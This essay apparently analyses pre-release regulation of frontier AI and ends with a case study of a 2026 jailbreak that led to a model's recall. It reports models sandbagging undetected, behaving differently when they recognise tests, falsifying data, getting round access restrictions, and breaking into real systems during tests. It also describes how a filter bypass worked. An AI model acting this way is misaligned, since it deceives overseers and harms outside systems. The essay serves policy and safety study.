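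The value of *r* depends most on whether a model is hosted or open-weight. Nobody can recall published weights, so *r* is close to 100% for open-weight models unless defences elsewhere stop the harm. Weak safeguards are a much stronger argument for a pre-release gate on open-weight models than on hosted ones. For hosted models, the argument is strong only if the harm would be very large and come too fast for monitoring to catch.

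### The dispute over licences in 2023

The debate about licensing began before the white paper appeared. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*). His proposed agency could also revoke licences and enforce safety standards. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, told the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Under this approach, an employer that used a model to choose staff would face rules, but the model's developer would not need a licence.

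IBM's approach suits harms that come from identifiable organisations, such as unfair hiring. It is much weaker against deliberate misuse, because a rule about how hospitals use AI does not affect a person who wants to make a toxin at home. Responding to the general idea of regulating by sector, Anderljung and colleagues argued that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments are harder to regulate than companies in safety-critical industries.

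Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, gave Anderljung and colleagues feedback on the white paper, then published a sharp critique of it. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) called its case for testing before deployment a "non-sequitur". He argued that a model is a mathematical function and does no harm until someone uses it. Like Narayanan and Kapoor a year later, he thought no developer could make a general-purpose tool impossible to misuse. He wanted governments to regulate uses and hold the people who cause harm liable.

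This objection is stronger against a licence to train models than against a gate on release, because strangers start using a model when it is released. A gate also doesn't need to guarantee safety. In the invented example above, the gate missed half of the dangerous models but was still worth having at an *r* of 80%.

Howard's more troubling argument was that if the public may use only restricted versions of a very powerful technology, the few people with full access gain an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the government that regulates them. Rivals would try to steal the model or join the company that owns it. A licensing board that decided who could build such systems might become the most powerful body in the world, and companies would have a strong incentive to capture it.

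Some of this would happen without licences, because companies already keep their best models on their own servers. Licensing adds to the problem when it prevents the release of open weights or raises costs for new companies. Anderljung and colleagues proposed subsidies for smaller developers. To prevent regulatory capture, they suggested consulting a wide range of interest groups, rotating officials between roles and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. These precautions are sensible, but none would give the public access to the full models, so Howard's main worry remains.

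Narayanan and Kapoor raised a more practical objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They wrote that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law and that governments could catch them only by watching data centres ever more closely. The cost of training also keeps falling. Training an image-recognition system to the same standard cost 44 times less in 2019 than in 2012. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, had cost less than $1 million to train. They therefore argued that licensing would delay malicious developers by "a few years" at most.

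If costs kept falling at the rate of that image-recognition example, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million about eight and a half years later. Training costs for language models may fall faster. But even a shorter delay could be valuable if people use it to prepare, which is why the UK AI Security Institute values strong safeguards on the most capable models. Until criminals can afford to train a frontier model, they depend on one that somebody else releases, and the companies that release such models are large, well known and easy to find.

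Narayanan and Kapoor also warned that licensing would leave the market to a handful of companies. Thousands of applications might then share one model's security flaws, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected everywhere. This warning is somewhat at odds with their claim that nobody could enforce the law, since an unenforceable law would not exclude many competitors. Both could be true if honest newcomers obeyed the law and criminals did not, which would be the worst outcome for a licence to develop models. A rule that covered only the release of the most capable models would affect far fewer newcomers.

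Other critics thought that a check at release would come too late. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, argued that an advanced AI system could do harm while its developer was still building or testing it, for example by escaping onto the internet or manipulating staff. He added that behavioral tests could not yet reliably show whether a finished system was safe, partly because a system with hidden goals would have reason to behave well until its release.

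A development licence would deal with Korzekwa's first point, and Anderljung and colleagues gave examples from other fields. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before their makers can test them, and laboratories that handle certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government and accept inspections. A development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training begins. But it would interfere with research on models that might turn out to be harmless, and would not make the tests more reliable.

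### What medicines can and cannot teach

Supporters of requiring approval before release often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI critic, recommended a similar system to Congress in 2023. Carpenter and Ezell examined the comparison in detail in *An FDA for AI?* (2024).

They stressed that approval regulation gives the regulator more than a veto. The regulator also makes the company test its product, and can insist on rigorous tests because the company needs its approval. The results then let the regulator make a sound decision. A drug company will also need approval for its next product, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator. AI developers, which release new models often, would have the same reason.

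The FDA's experience also suggests that regulators lose much of this influence once they approve a drug. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, they had completed only 26. The same could happen if regulators allowed an AI model to be released and demanded more tests afterwards.

The comparison with drug approval has other weaknesses. A medicine stays the same after approval, whereas customers can fine-tune a model or connect it to new tools, so the regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. They have decades of data on liver damage, for instance, and trials large enough to estimate how often it happens. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and there may be kinds that no one has thought of.

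Developers can misjudge even a familiar medical risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes software from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

Also, no government supervises AI developers as closely as the US supervises banks. Carpenter and Ezell note that US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and regulators receive hundreds of measurements from each bank every quarter. Regulators might still detect unreported AI models, because training one takes huge computing facilities.

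Carpenter and Ezell concluded that the conditions for approval regulation might not exist yet but could develop. The FDA's veto over drugs also developed over time. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect medicines already on sale and remove them. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, after a crisis, and in 1962 Congress began to require proof that drugs worked. European countries, which had been more lenient, later moved towards the American system.

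AI regulation could grow in the same way. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) warned that a single powerful AI agency could duplicate or contradict the work of existing agencies. It recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents, along with outside audits under government supervision, so that officials could learn about risks and check companies' claims without a large new staff.

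The weakness of this gradual approach is that the FDA learned partly from disasters that the country recovered from, while Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the most severe AI risks might create conditions that are hard to escape. Starting with reports and audits makes sense for harms that leave time to correct the rules. For harms that do not, a government would need to build its testing capacity before the first disaster.

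### Making developers pay

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts could do much to reduce this risk. He favoured strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system causes even if it was careful. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care. Shavell had shown that negligence gives firms no reason to do less of a dangerous activity, because a careful firm pays nothing however much risk remains. An AI company that met the standard of care could therefore keep releasing risky models without paying for the harm they cause.

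Courts can also raise damages to make up for accidents that don't lead to a successful lawsuit. If victims sue successfully after only one accident in five, Shavell's rule is to award five times the harm, so that the company's average payment per accident equals the harm. This fails if the award would bankrupt the company.

Weil proposed making companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens, in cases where they could afford the damages. Suppose an AI system causes $100 million of damage in an accident that had a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a $1 trillion disaster. The court would add the expected cost of that disaster, $1 billion, as punitive damages. Weil also wanted developers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to examine the developers' precautions.

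The proposal has an advantage over requiring approval before release, because it leaves safety decisions to the people who know the model best. But it depends on smaller accidents occurring before the large one, and on courts estimating the chance of something that has never happened. An estimate that was too high or too low would do harm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *Litigation and Regulation*, argued that when courts make errors, the threat of unpredictable lawsuits discourages useful activity, and that clear safety standards set in advance can sometimes encourage it.

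Regulation before release and liability after it can work together, as in Shavell's model. A regulator might check only that a model doesn't give novices serious help with weapons, and leave fraud, privacy and ordinary security failures to the courts. A check this narrow would block fewer acceptable models than a broader one.

### Preparing society for misuse

Another option is to make misuse less harmful. For example, Anderljung and colleagues noted that companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer used AI. Howard also wanted governments to protect sensitive equipment. He argued that AI should be able to identify what needs protection, because a system that could not identify a weak point could not exploit it either. He admitted that securing every desktop DNA printer would be a big job, but thought it smaller and less intrusive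 than restricting the world's computers.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Bernardi, Anderljung and colleagues, distinguishes measures that avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy its effects. A country preparing for an AI-assisted attack on its power grid, for example, might prosecute would-be attackers, strengthen the grid's security and keep backup power ready. The paper argues that society will need such measures because restrictions on AI models become harder to maintain as it gets cheaper to build a model with a given ability.

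Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, made a similar argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She used the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when the first company builds a model with a dangerous ability and when many people can obtain one. She urged governments to use that time to prepare, instead of trying to restrict the ability forever.

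Adaptation can be slow, because defenders may need years to replace vulnerable equipment, and the public pays much of the cost of a danger that AI companies created. Some attacks may remain hard to defend against even after long preparation. Defenders also lose their time to prepare if the first company to build a dangerous model publishes its weights immediately. A pre-release rule that delayed publication would therefore support Toner's strategy, even though she opposed lasting restrictions.

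Successful preparation would in turn weaken the case for the gate. In the invented example, if better defences cut the possible harm from $100 billion to $50 billion, the gate could prevent at most $0.5 billion of harm per release but would still cost $0.69 billion. It would no longer be worth having, even if all the harm occurred before anyone could act.

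## What a test before release can and cannot establish

The value of a gate depends on how well its tests separate dangerous models from acceptable ones. Take again the invented gate that catches half of the dangerous models and blocks 10% of the acceptable ones, when 2% of releases are dangerous. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it passed is

(0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

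A pass lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 2% to 1.1%. If the test caught 90% of dangerous models, a pass would lower it to about 0.2%. In 2023 nobody knew which figure was more realistic. Developers, governments and independent testers have since published many results, along with some of their mistakes.

### The four risk levels of 2023

The four-level protocol that Anderljung and colleagues sketched attaches a release rule to each level of risk:

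| Assessed risk to public safety | Release rule | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk, even with substantial later enhancements | No extra restrictions | A chatbot that can answer elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | Careful monitoring, and limits on passing the weights to high-risk parties | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas |
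| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | The best available safeguards, such as identity checks and limits on fine-tuning | An assistant that can help create vaccines, but could also predict which pathogens would evade them |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce with enough confidence | No release; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it | An assistant that can design a pathogen able to cause a pandemic and order its manufacture |

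Suppose a developer builds a biology assistant. Testers find that it summarises research well but proposes nothing new, so the developer releases it through an API and monitors how customers use it. The developer could stop monitoring after a year without bad news, but after eight months a customer connects the model to a design tool, and a repeat assessment shows that the combination can predict which virus variants would escape a vaccine. The developer now has to check customers' identities, restrict fine-tuning and test whether these safeguards work. If they don't, it has to withdraw the model.

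### Two different gates

The protocol mixes two questions that need different evidence. A capability gate tests whether a model would be dangerous without safeguards, while a safeguard gate tests whether the safeguards are good enough to release such a model anyway.

Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could produce propaganda and whether it would. It first tested a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards, and found it well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign by itself. The fully trained model, tested next, refused the tasks. Its refusals matter less given the first result, because a jailbreak can only unlock abilities that the model has.

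The safeguard gate exists because developers can't be sure that their safeguards will hold, but it requires testers to be sure of the same thing, often within days or weeks. Testers can prove that a jailbreak exists by finding one, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that there are none.

Suppose testers make *n* independent attempts and all fail. The highest success rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives roughly

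*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If testers try 10,000 attacks and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be 0.03%. Attackers who then made 10,000 attempts would have up to a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that attackers choose from the same attacks as the testers, when real attackers can invent new ones for as long as the model is on sale.

Testing safeguards before release establishes little about an open-weight model, because users can remove them, so the release decision has to rest on the model's capabilities. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes one such decision. Testers measured the model's scientific knowledge and its ability to design experiments, and concluded that releasing it openly was unlikely to add to the risk of chemical or biological catastrophe. They acknowledged that the tests did not cover every ability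 that might help an attacker.

Developers of the strongest models can no longer count on tests to rule out dangerous capabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices making biological weapons. In April 2026, Anthropic found it hard to determine whether Claude Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, so it applied its strongest filters. When capability tests cannot rule out a danger, the release decision depends on tests of the safeguards, where a good result is harder to trust.

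### Drawing out what a model can do

Written questions are the cheapest way to test for dangerous abilities. They can exaggerate the danger because, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, a good score may not predict success in a laboratory. Developers can also train a model to do well on a test without improving the ability the test is meant to measure.

Trials with people come closer to real misuse. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), researchers had 527 people without specialist knowledge write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and 67 experts judged the plans. Some results met or approached the danger thresholds the researchers set in advance, most notably for radiological attacks. But the experts could judge the plans only on paper, because letting participants carry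 them out would be unethical. Even the largest trials therefore cannot show whether a convincing plan would produce a working weapon.

Other errors make a model look safer than it is. A model that refuses a test question gets no credit for knowing the answer. OpenAI corrects for this by counting refusals as successes, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, refuses 25 and gets 15 wrong, its raw score is 60% and its corrected score is 85%. The corrected score is the most the model could have scored without refusals, so it is the safer number to use for a release decision.

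Tests can also become too easy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score shows only the minimum a model can do. OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test based on 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

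Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos Preview, which reached the top scores on many of its most objective tests, so the company had to rely more on past trends and its staff's impressions. It also discovered late that oversights had put it at risk of underestimating the model, and it was not confident that it had found them all. Anthropic had more access to the model than any regulator is likely to get.

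A model could hide an ability by performing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that when OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag, monitors designed to catch this failed to detect it. The experiment shows that Astra can sandbag undetected, but not that it does so without being told to.

### Attacking the safeguards

Testers need to state how many attempts the attacker gets in a safeguard test. In its tests with attackers that adapt to the model's replies, OpenAI counts a defence as successful only if it survives every one of a given number of attempts. Gray Swan, a security company, took a similar approach when it tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could lead GPT-6 Astra into harmful actions such as stealing data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, reports an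 estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

If the attempts were independent and equally difficult, 8.5% over 15 attempts would mean about 0.6% per attempt. A developer that published only the single-attempt rate would make the same model look 14 times as safe. A regulator comparing models would therefore have to fix the number of attempts and the attacker's tools in advance.

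Red-teaming results can also change with the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the tools available, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues called for outside testers with enough expertise, access, money and time, and warned that shallow testing could give false assurance.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It had high-volume access with the model's written reasoning visible for only two of those days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence either way, partly because the testing period was short.

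The UK AI Security Institute had a better arrangement for testing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025. It met OpenAI roughly weekly and received special versions of the systems and non-public testing resources. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), which reproduces an OpenAI statement, adds that this access exposed failures that outside attackers would have found harder to reproduce. US government testers also demonstrated an attack that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the underlying problems within one business day. Repeated rounds of testing are more useful than a single examination because testers can attack the developer's fix for each weakness.

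### Models that recognise a test

Apollo had another reason to distrust its results, because Astra's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. This happened in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the lower of these settings. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do for customers.

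The problem existed before language models. Korzekwa recounts an experiment in which a researcher tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. He measured how fast each mutant reproduced in an isolated test environment and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop reproducing there, while still reproducing quickly outside it.

In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests, which put Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme situations meant to tempt it into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a crime. The company said it did so because the model had often written that it was being tested, and had probably recognised the tests at other times without saying so (quoted in Willison, 2025).

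Later system cards also report that models suspect they are being tested. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models. The company also examined signals inside Claude Mythos Preview and found unspoken suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from its behavioural tests, according to notes by hugobowne (*Section 4a*). It reported significant awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always voice. Testers who read only a model's reasoning will therefore miss some cases.

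A model can behave worse, as well as better, because it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the rules didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the rules excluded internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, so the institute could not tell whether it would have done the same to real targets.

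More realistic tests help. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own employees' work and had Astra continue each one. Astra's reasoning suggested awareness of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, a far lower share than in Apollo's scenarios. Monitors flagged 34 cases of serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The improvement was about as large when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had shown signs of suspecting a test. But replaying employees' past work cannot reproduce the requests that criminals, or millions of outside users, will make.

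*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that Astra's results fit a "whack-a-mole" approach, in which training removes the particular faults that testers look for but leaves their cause in place. OpenAI's best answer is a test it built after it finished training Astra. In simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round a warning or access restriction in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. Astra's better behaviour did extend to an unfamiliar test, but it still failed in about one run in five, so the whack-a-mole explanation remains plausible.

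Test awareness is a smaller problem for deliberate misuse, because a filter separate from the model gives the same text the same score whether a tester or a malicious user wrote it. Awareness most undermines tests of how a model behaves when nobody is trying to misuse it, and the 2023 argument also covered accidents that happen without misuse.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

No single test can settle whether a release is safe enough, so somebody has to combine the results of several. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how a developer could do this with a safety case. The developer must argue that the system is safe, and reviewers assume it is unsafe until the argument convinces them. The method spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s led people to doubt that following design rules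 was enough.

A safety case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrated with an imaginary model:

- The scope states where the argument applies. The imaginary model is available through an API to anyone with an account, and the argument allows for a year of expected improvements from better prompting and tools. After that, the developer has to write a new case.
- The objective defines "safe enough". The chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people must be below one in ten million a year.
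- The argument connects the evidence to the objective. Here, it is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event.
- The evidence includes test results, red-teamers' reports and forecasts of later improvements.

The developer of a more capable model would have to argue that the model's safeguards work, or that the model would not use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make such arguments reliably for future systems with more dangerous abilities.

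A safety case for this objective depends heavily on judgement. Showing from experience alone that a yearly risk is below one in ten million would take about 30 million years without a disaster, by the same arithmetic as for jailbreaks. The developer therefore has to reach that number by reasoning about what an attacker would need and what the model can't do. If the reasoning omits a route to disaster, more testing of the other routes will not correct the mistake.

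Critics of safety cases in other industries say these documents give false assurance, because good ones are hard to write and review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners think they work. Their clearest benefit is that they expose assumptions. For instance, a reviewer can see that the imaginary developer has allowed for one year of improvements and ask why it didn't allow for two.

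### Harm before release

The kind of harm before release that Korzekwa warned about has now happened. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The danger arose because the models wrongly believed they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

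In a similar incident at OpenAI, AI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. It believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident, which suggests that the models were less restricted inside the company than outside.

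Testers have to remove safeguards to measure what a model can do, so a law that requires more testing for dangerous abilities could also cause more accidents of this kind. Such a law would need to set rules for the tests and for use by the developer's own staff. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to check models before internal use. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff widely use an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, about six weeks before it published the system card. OpenAI introduced tests that its models must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access.

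### Releases that tests have changed

Despite these limits, tests have changed what developers release. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview. Tests showed that it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, to find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic said its own safety policy had not required this restriction.

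In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi compared Anthropic's decision with OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had acted out of general caution, without knowing what its model might do, and GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Anthropic, by contrast, had seen its model break into software that billions of people use. Because better testing had identified a specific danger, Anthropic could choose a specific remedy, which was to give defenders access to the model first.

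OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in 2026 after concluding that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. It used the time to strengthen protections against misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. It released Astra in September but at first let only a small group of testers use the model's advanced hacking abilities.

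The trial with 527 participants also led the developer to add safeguards in the areas of concern before releasing the model more widely. In a second round of testing, the model fell below the danger thresholds. This is good evidence that the safeguards would hinder ordinary users like those in the trial, but weaker evidence that they would hinder skilled jailbreakers.

In each of these cases, the developer decided what to do about the result. The cases show that tests can be informative enough to act on, as premise 4 requires, and that some developers will act without a legal requirement, at least when the finding is dramatic. A developer under more commercial pressure might read an ambiguous result differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

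### Questions a gate can settle

A pre-release test is most reliable when it finds something. If a model builds working attacks on previously unknown flaws, or a jailbreak draws out detailed weapons advice, the finding stands however realistic the test was, though experts may still disagree about how much harm would follow. A test can also establish whether a model resists a list of known jailbreaks, and which of two models holds out longer against the same attackers. Two of the four leading developers in FAR.AI's 2026 comparison would have failed even a test limited to known jailbreaks.

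A test before release can justify clearing a model with reasonable confidence if the model falls far short of a dangerous level of ability, even after testers have removed its refusals, fine-tuned it and given it good tools. The margin has to be wide enough to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet. Only this kind of clearance makes sense for open-weight models, and fewer of the strongest models will qualify as their abilities grow.

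If a hosted model is dangerous without its safeguards, a pass shows only that particular testers failed to bypass those safeguards with the tools and time they had. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5 before launch, but the government still forced it offline over a jailbreak. A regulator could reasonably permit such a release, but should require continued testing and the ability to withdraw the model quickly. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for models with obvious dangers or obviously weak safeguards, and weakest for a dangerous model whose safeguards have withstood every attack so far.

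## The 2026 recall of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was a dangerous model with unusually strong safeguards. Testers spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Three days after the release, the US government forced the model offline because of a jailbreak. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no shared method for assessing its severity.

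### Three days in June

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter blocks a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

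US and UK government testers had helped to attack the safeguards. In a bounty programme, outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had "made progress" towards one in a short test, but the institute seems to have come closer than that phrase suggests. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) cites Anthropic's own report on the model, according to which the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and had extended it to longer, multi-step tasks within days. Anthropic could still write that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because it reserves the term for methods that let someone use the model as if it had no safeguards.

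Anthropic had told the government several times when it planned to launch Fable, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On the evening of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

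Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., by the company's account, they gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down because of a national security threat they did not describe. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals from using either version. US export rules treat giving technology to a non-citizen as an export even inside the country (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*), so the ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

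According to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), the United States had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

### What Amazon's researchers found

Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable refused to check this code for security problems but would repair it, which also meant finding the flaws. Anthropic later disclosed that in one case Fable wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

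Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight other models Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's paper gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about the technique itself. The researchers used only flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves, so they did not test whether the technique would get Fable to find flaws that weaker models miss. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos-class models, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the paper.

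### The government's reasons

The order did not include details of the national security concern, so the government's case comes from later statements and anonymous officials. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted reluctantly when Amodei refused. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a senior White House official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". It also reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing Fable.

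The two sides' accounts of Friday are fairly compatible and differ mainly over whether officials had told Anthropic enough to act on. Anthropic kept the model online and believed the jailbreak was too minor to justify a shutdown. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident" and that a fix or a temporary pause would have prevented the order.

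Officials also had a reason for treating Fable differently from other models. One told Axios that no other model on the market exceeded Mythos's level of ability. Anthropic itself supports this concern by saying that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. When a filter on such a model fails, officials can't immediately know how far the failure extends, so a pause while they find out is easier to defend than a judgement that the jailbreak was severe.

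Other explanations for the order have less support. Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China of having already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said that the White House never raised Chinese access with the company. Critics also suspected a political motive. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused terms that would have allowed the military to use its models for any lawful purpose. An unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat" and that Anthropic's decision to consult her had not helped. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Outsiders can't determine the motive without the government's technical findings.

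### The objections of security researchers

Moussouris argued that Fable had done what a defender needs. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and test the repair, and she wrote that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at defence. Attackers would lose little, because they could use foreign and open-weight models that US export controls do not cover.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter in which about 100 security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. The signatories wrote that they already used other models to find and exploit flaws, and that Mythos-class models were good at this but "not uniquely good". CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* points out that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which also finds and repairs flaws.

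Moussouris knows both subjects well. She sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and helped renegotiate international export controls on hacking software. But Anthropic chose her as its reviewer, and by her own account the colleagues who signed the letter had not read Amazon's paper. Their letter is good evidence that defenders rely on these models, but it provides little evidence about this jailbreak. Their claim that Mythos-class models are not unique is also hard to reconcile with what Anthropic says about Mythos 5.

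### The safety margin

Anthropic's filters were meant to block some of this work even if repairing code is harmless. Anthropic explains this by a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the filters block on purpose. Only requests that look clearly safe get through, so the filters are more likely to catch a harmful request that is slightly disguised. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

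In July Anthropic published a list of what Fable's cybersecurity filters are meant to do:

| Type of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good users |
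| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic says Amazon's finding falls within its safety margin. If that is right, the number of ways past a model's filters is a poor measure of its danger. According to Anthropic, GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a bypass, so using it to find them would not have counted as a jailbreak. Anthropic had blocked more, which gave researchers more to get past. If a government punishes every bypass equally, developers will have a reason to shrink their margins, which would let more dangerous requests through.

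The weakness of this defence is that Anthropic decides where the margin ends. The company published the detailed list only after the government had lifted the controls, so officials could not have used it in June to check whether the jailbreak had reached anything dangerous.

### No model would pass a test of zero jailbreaks

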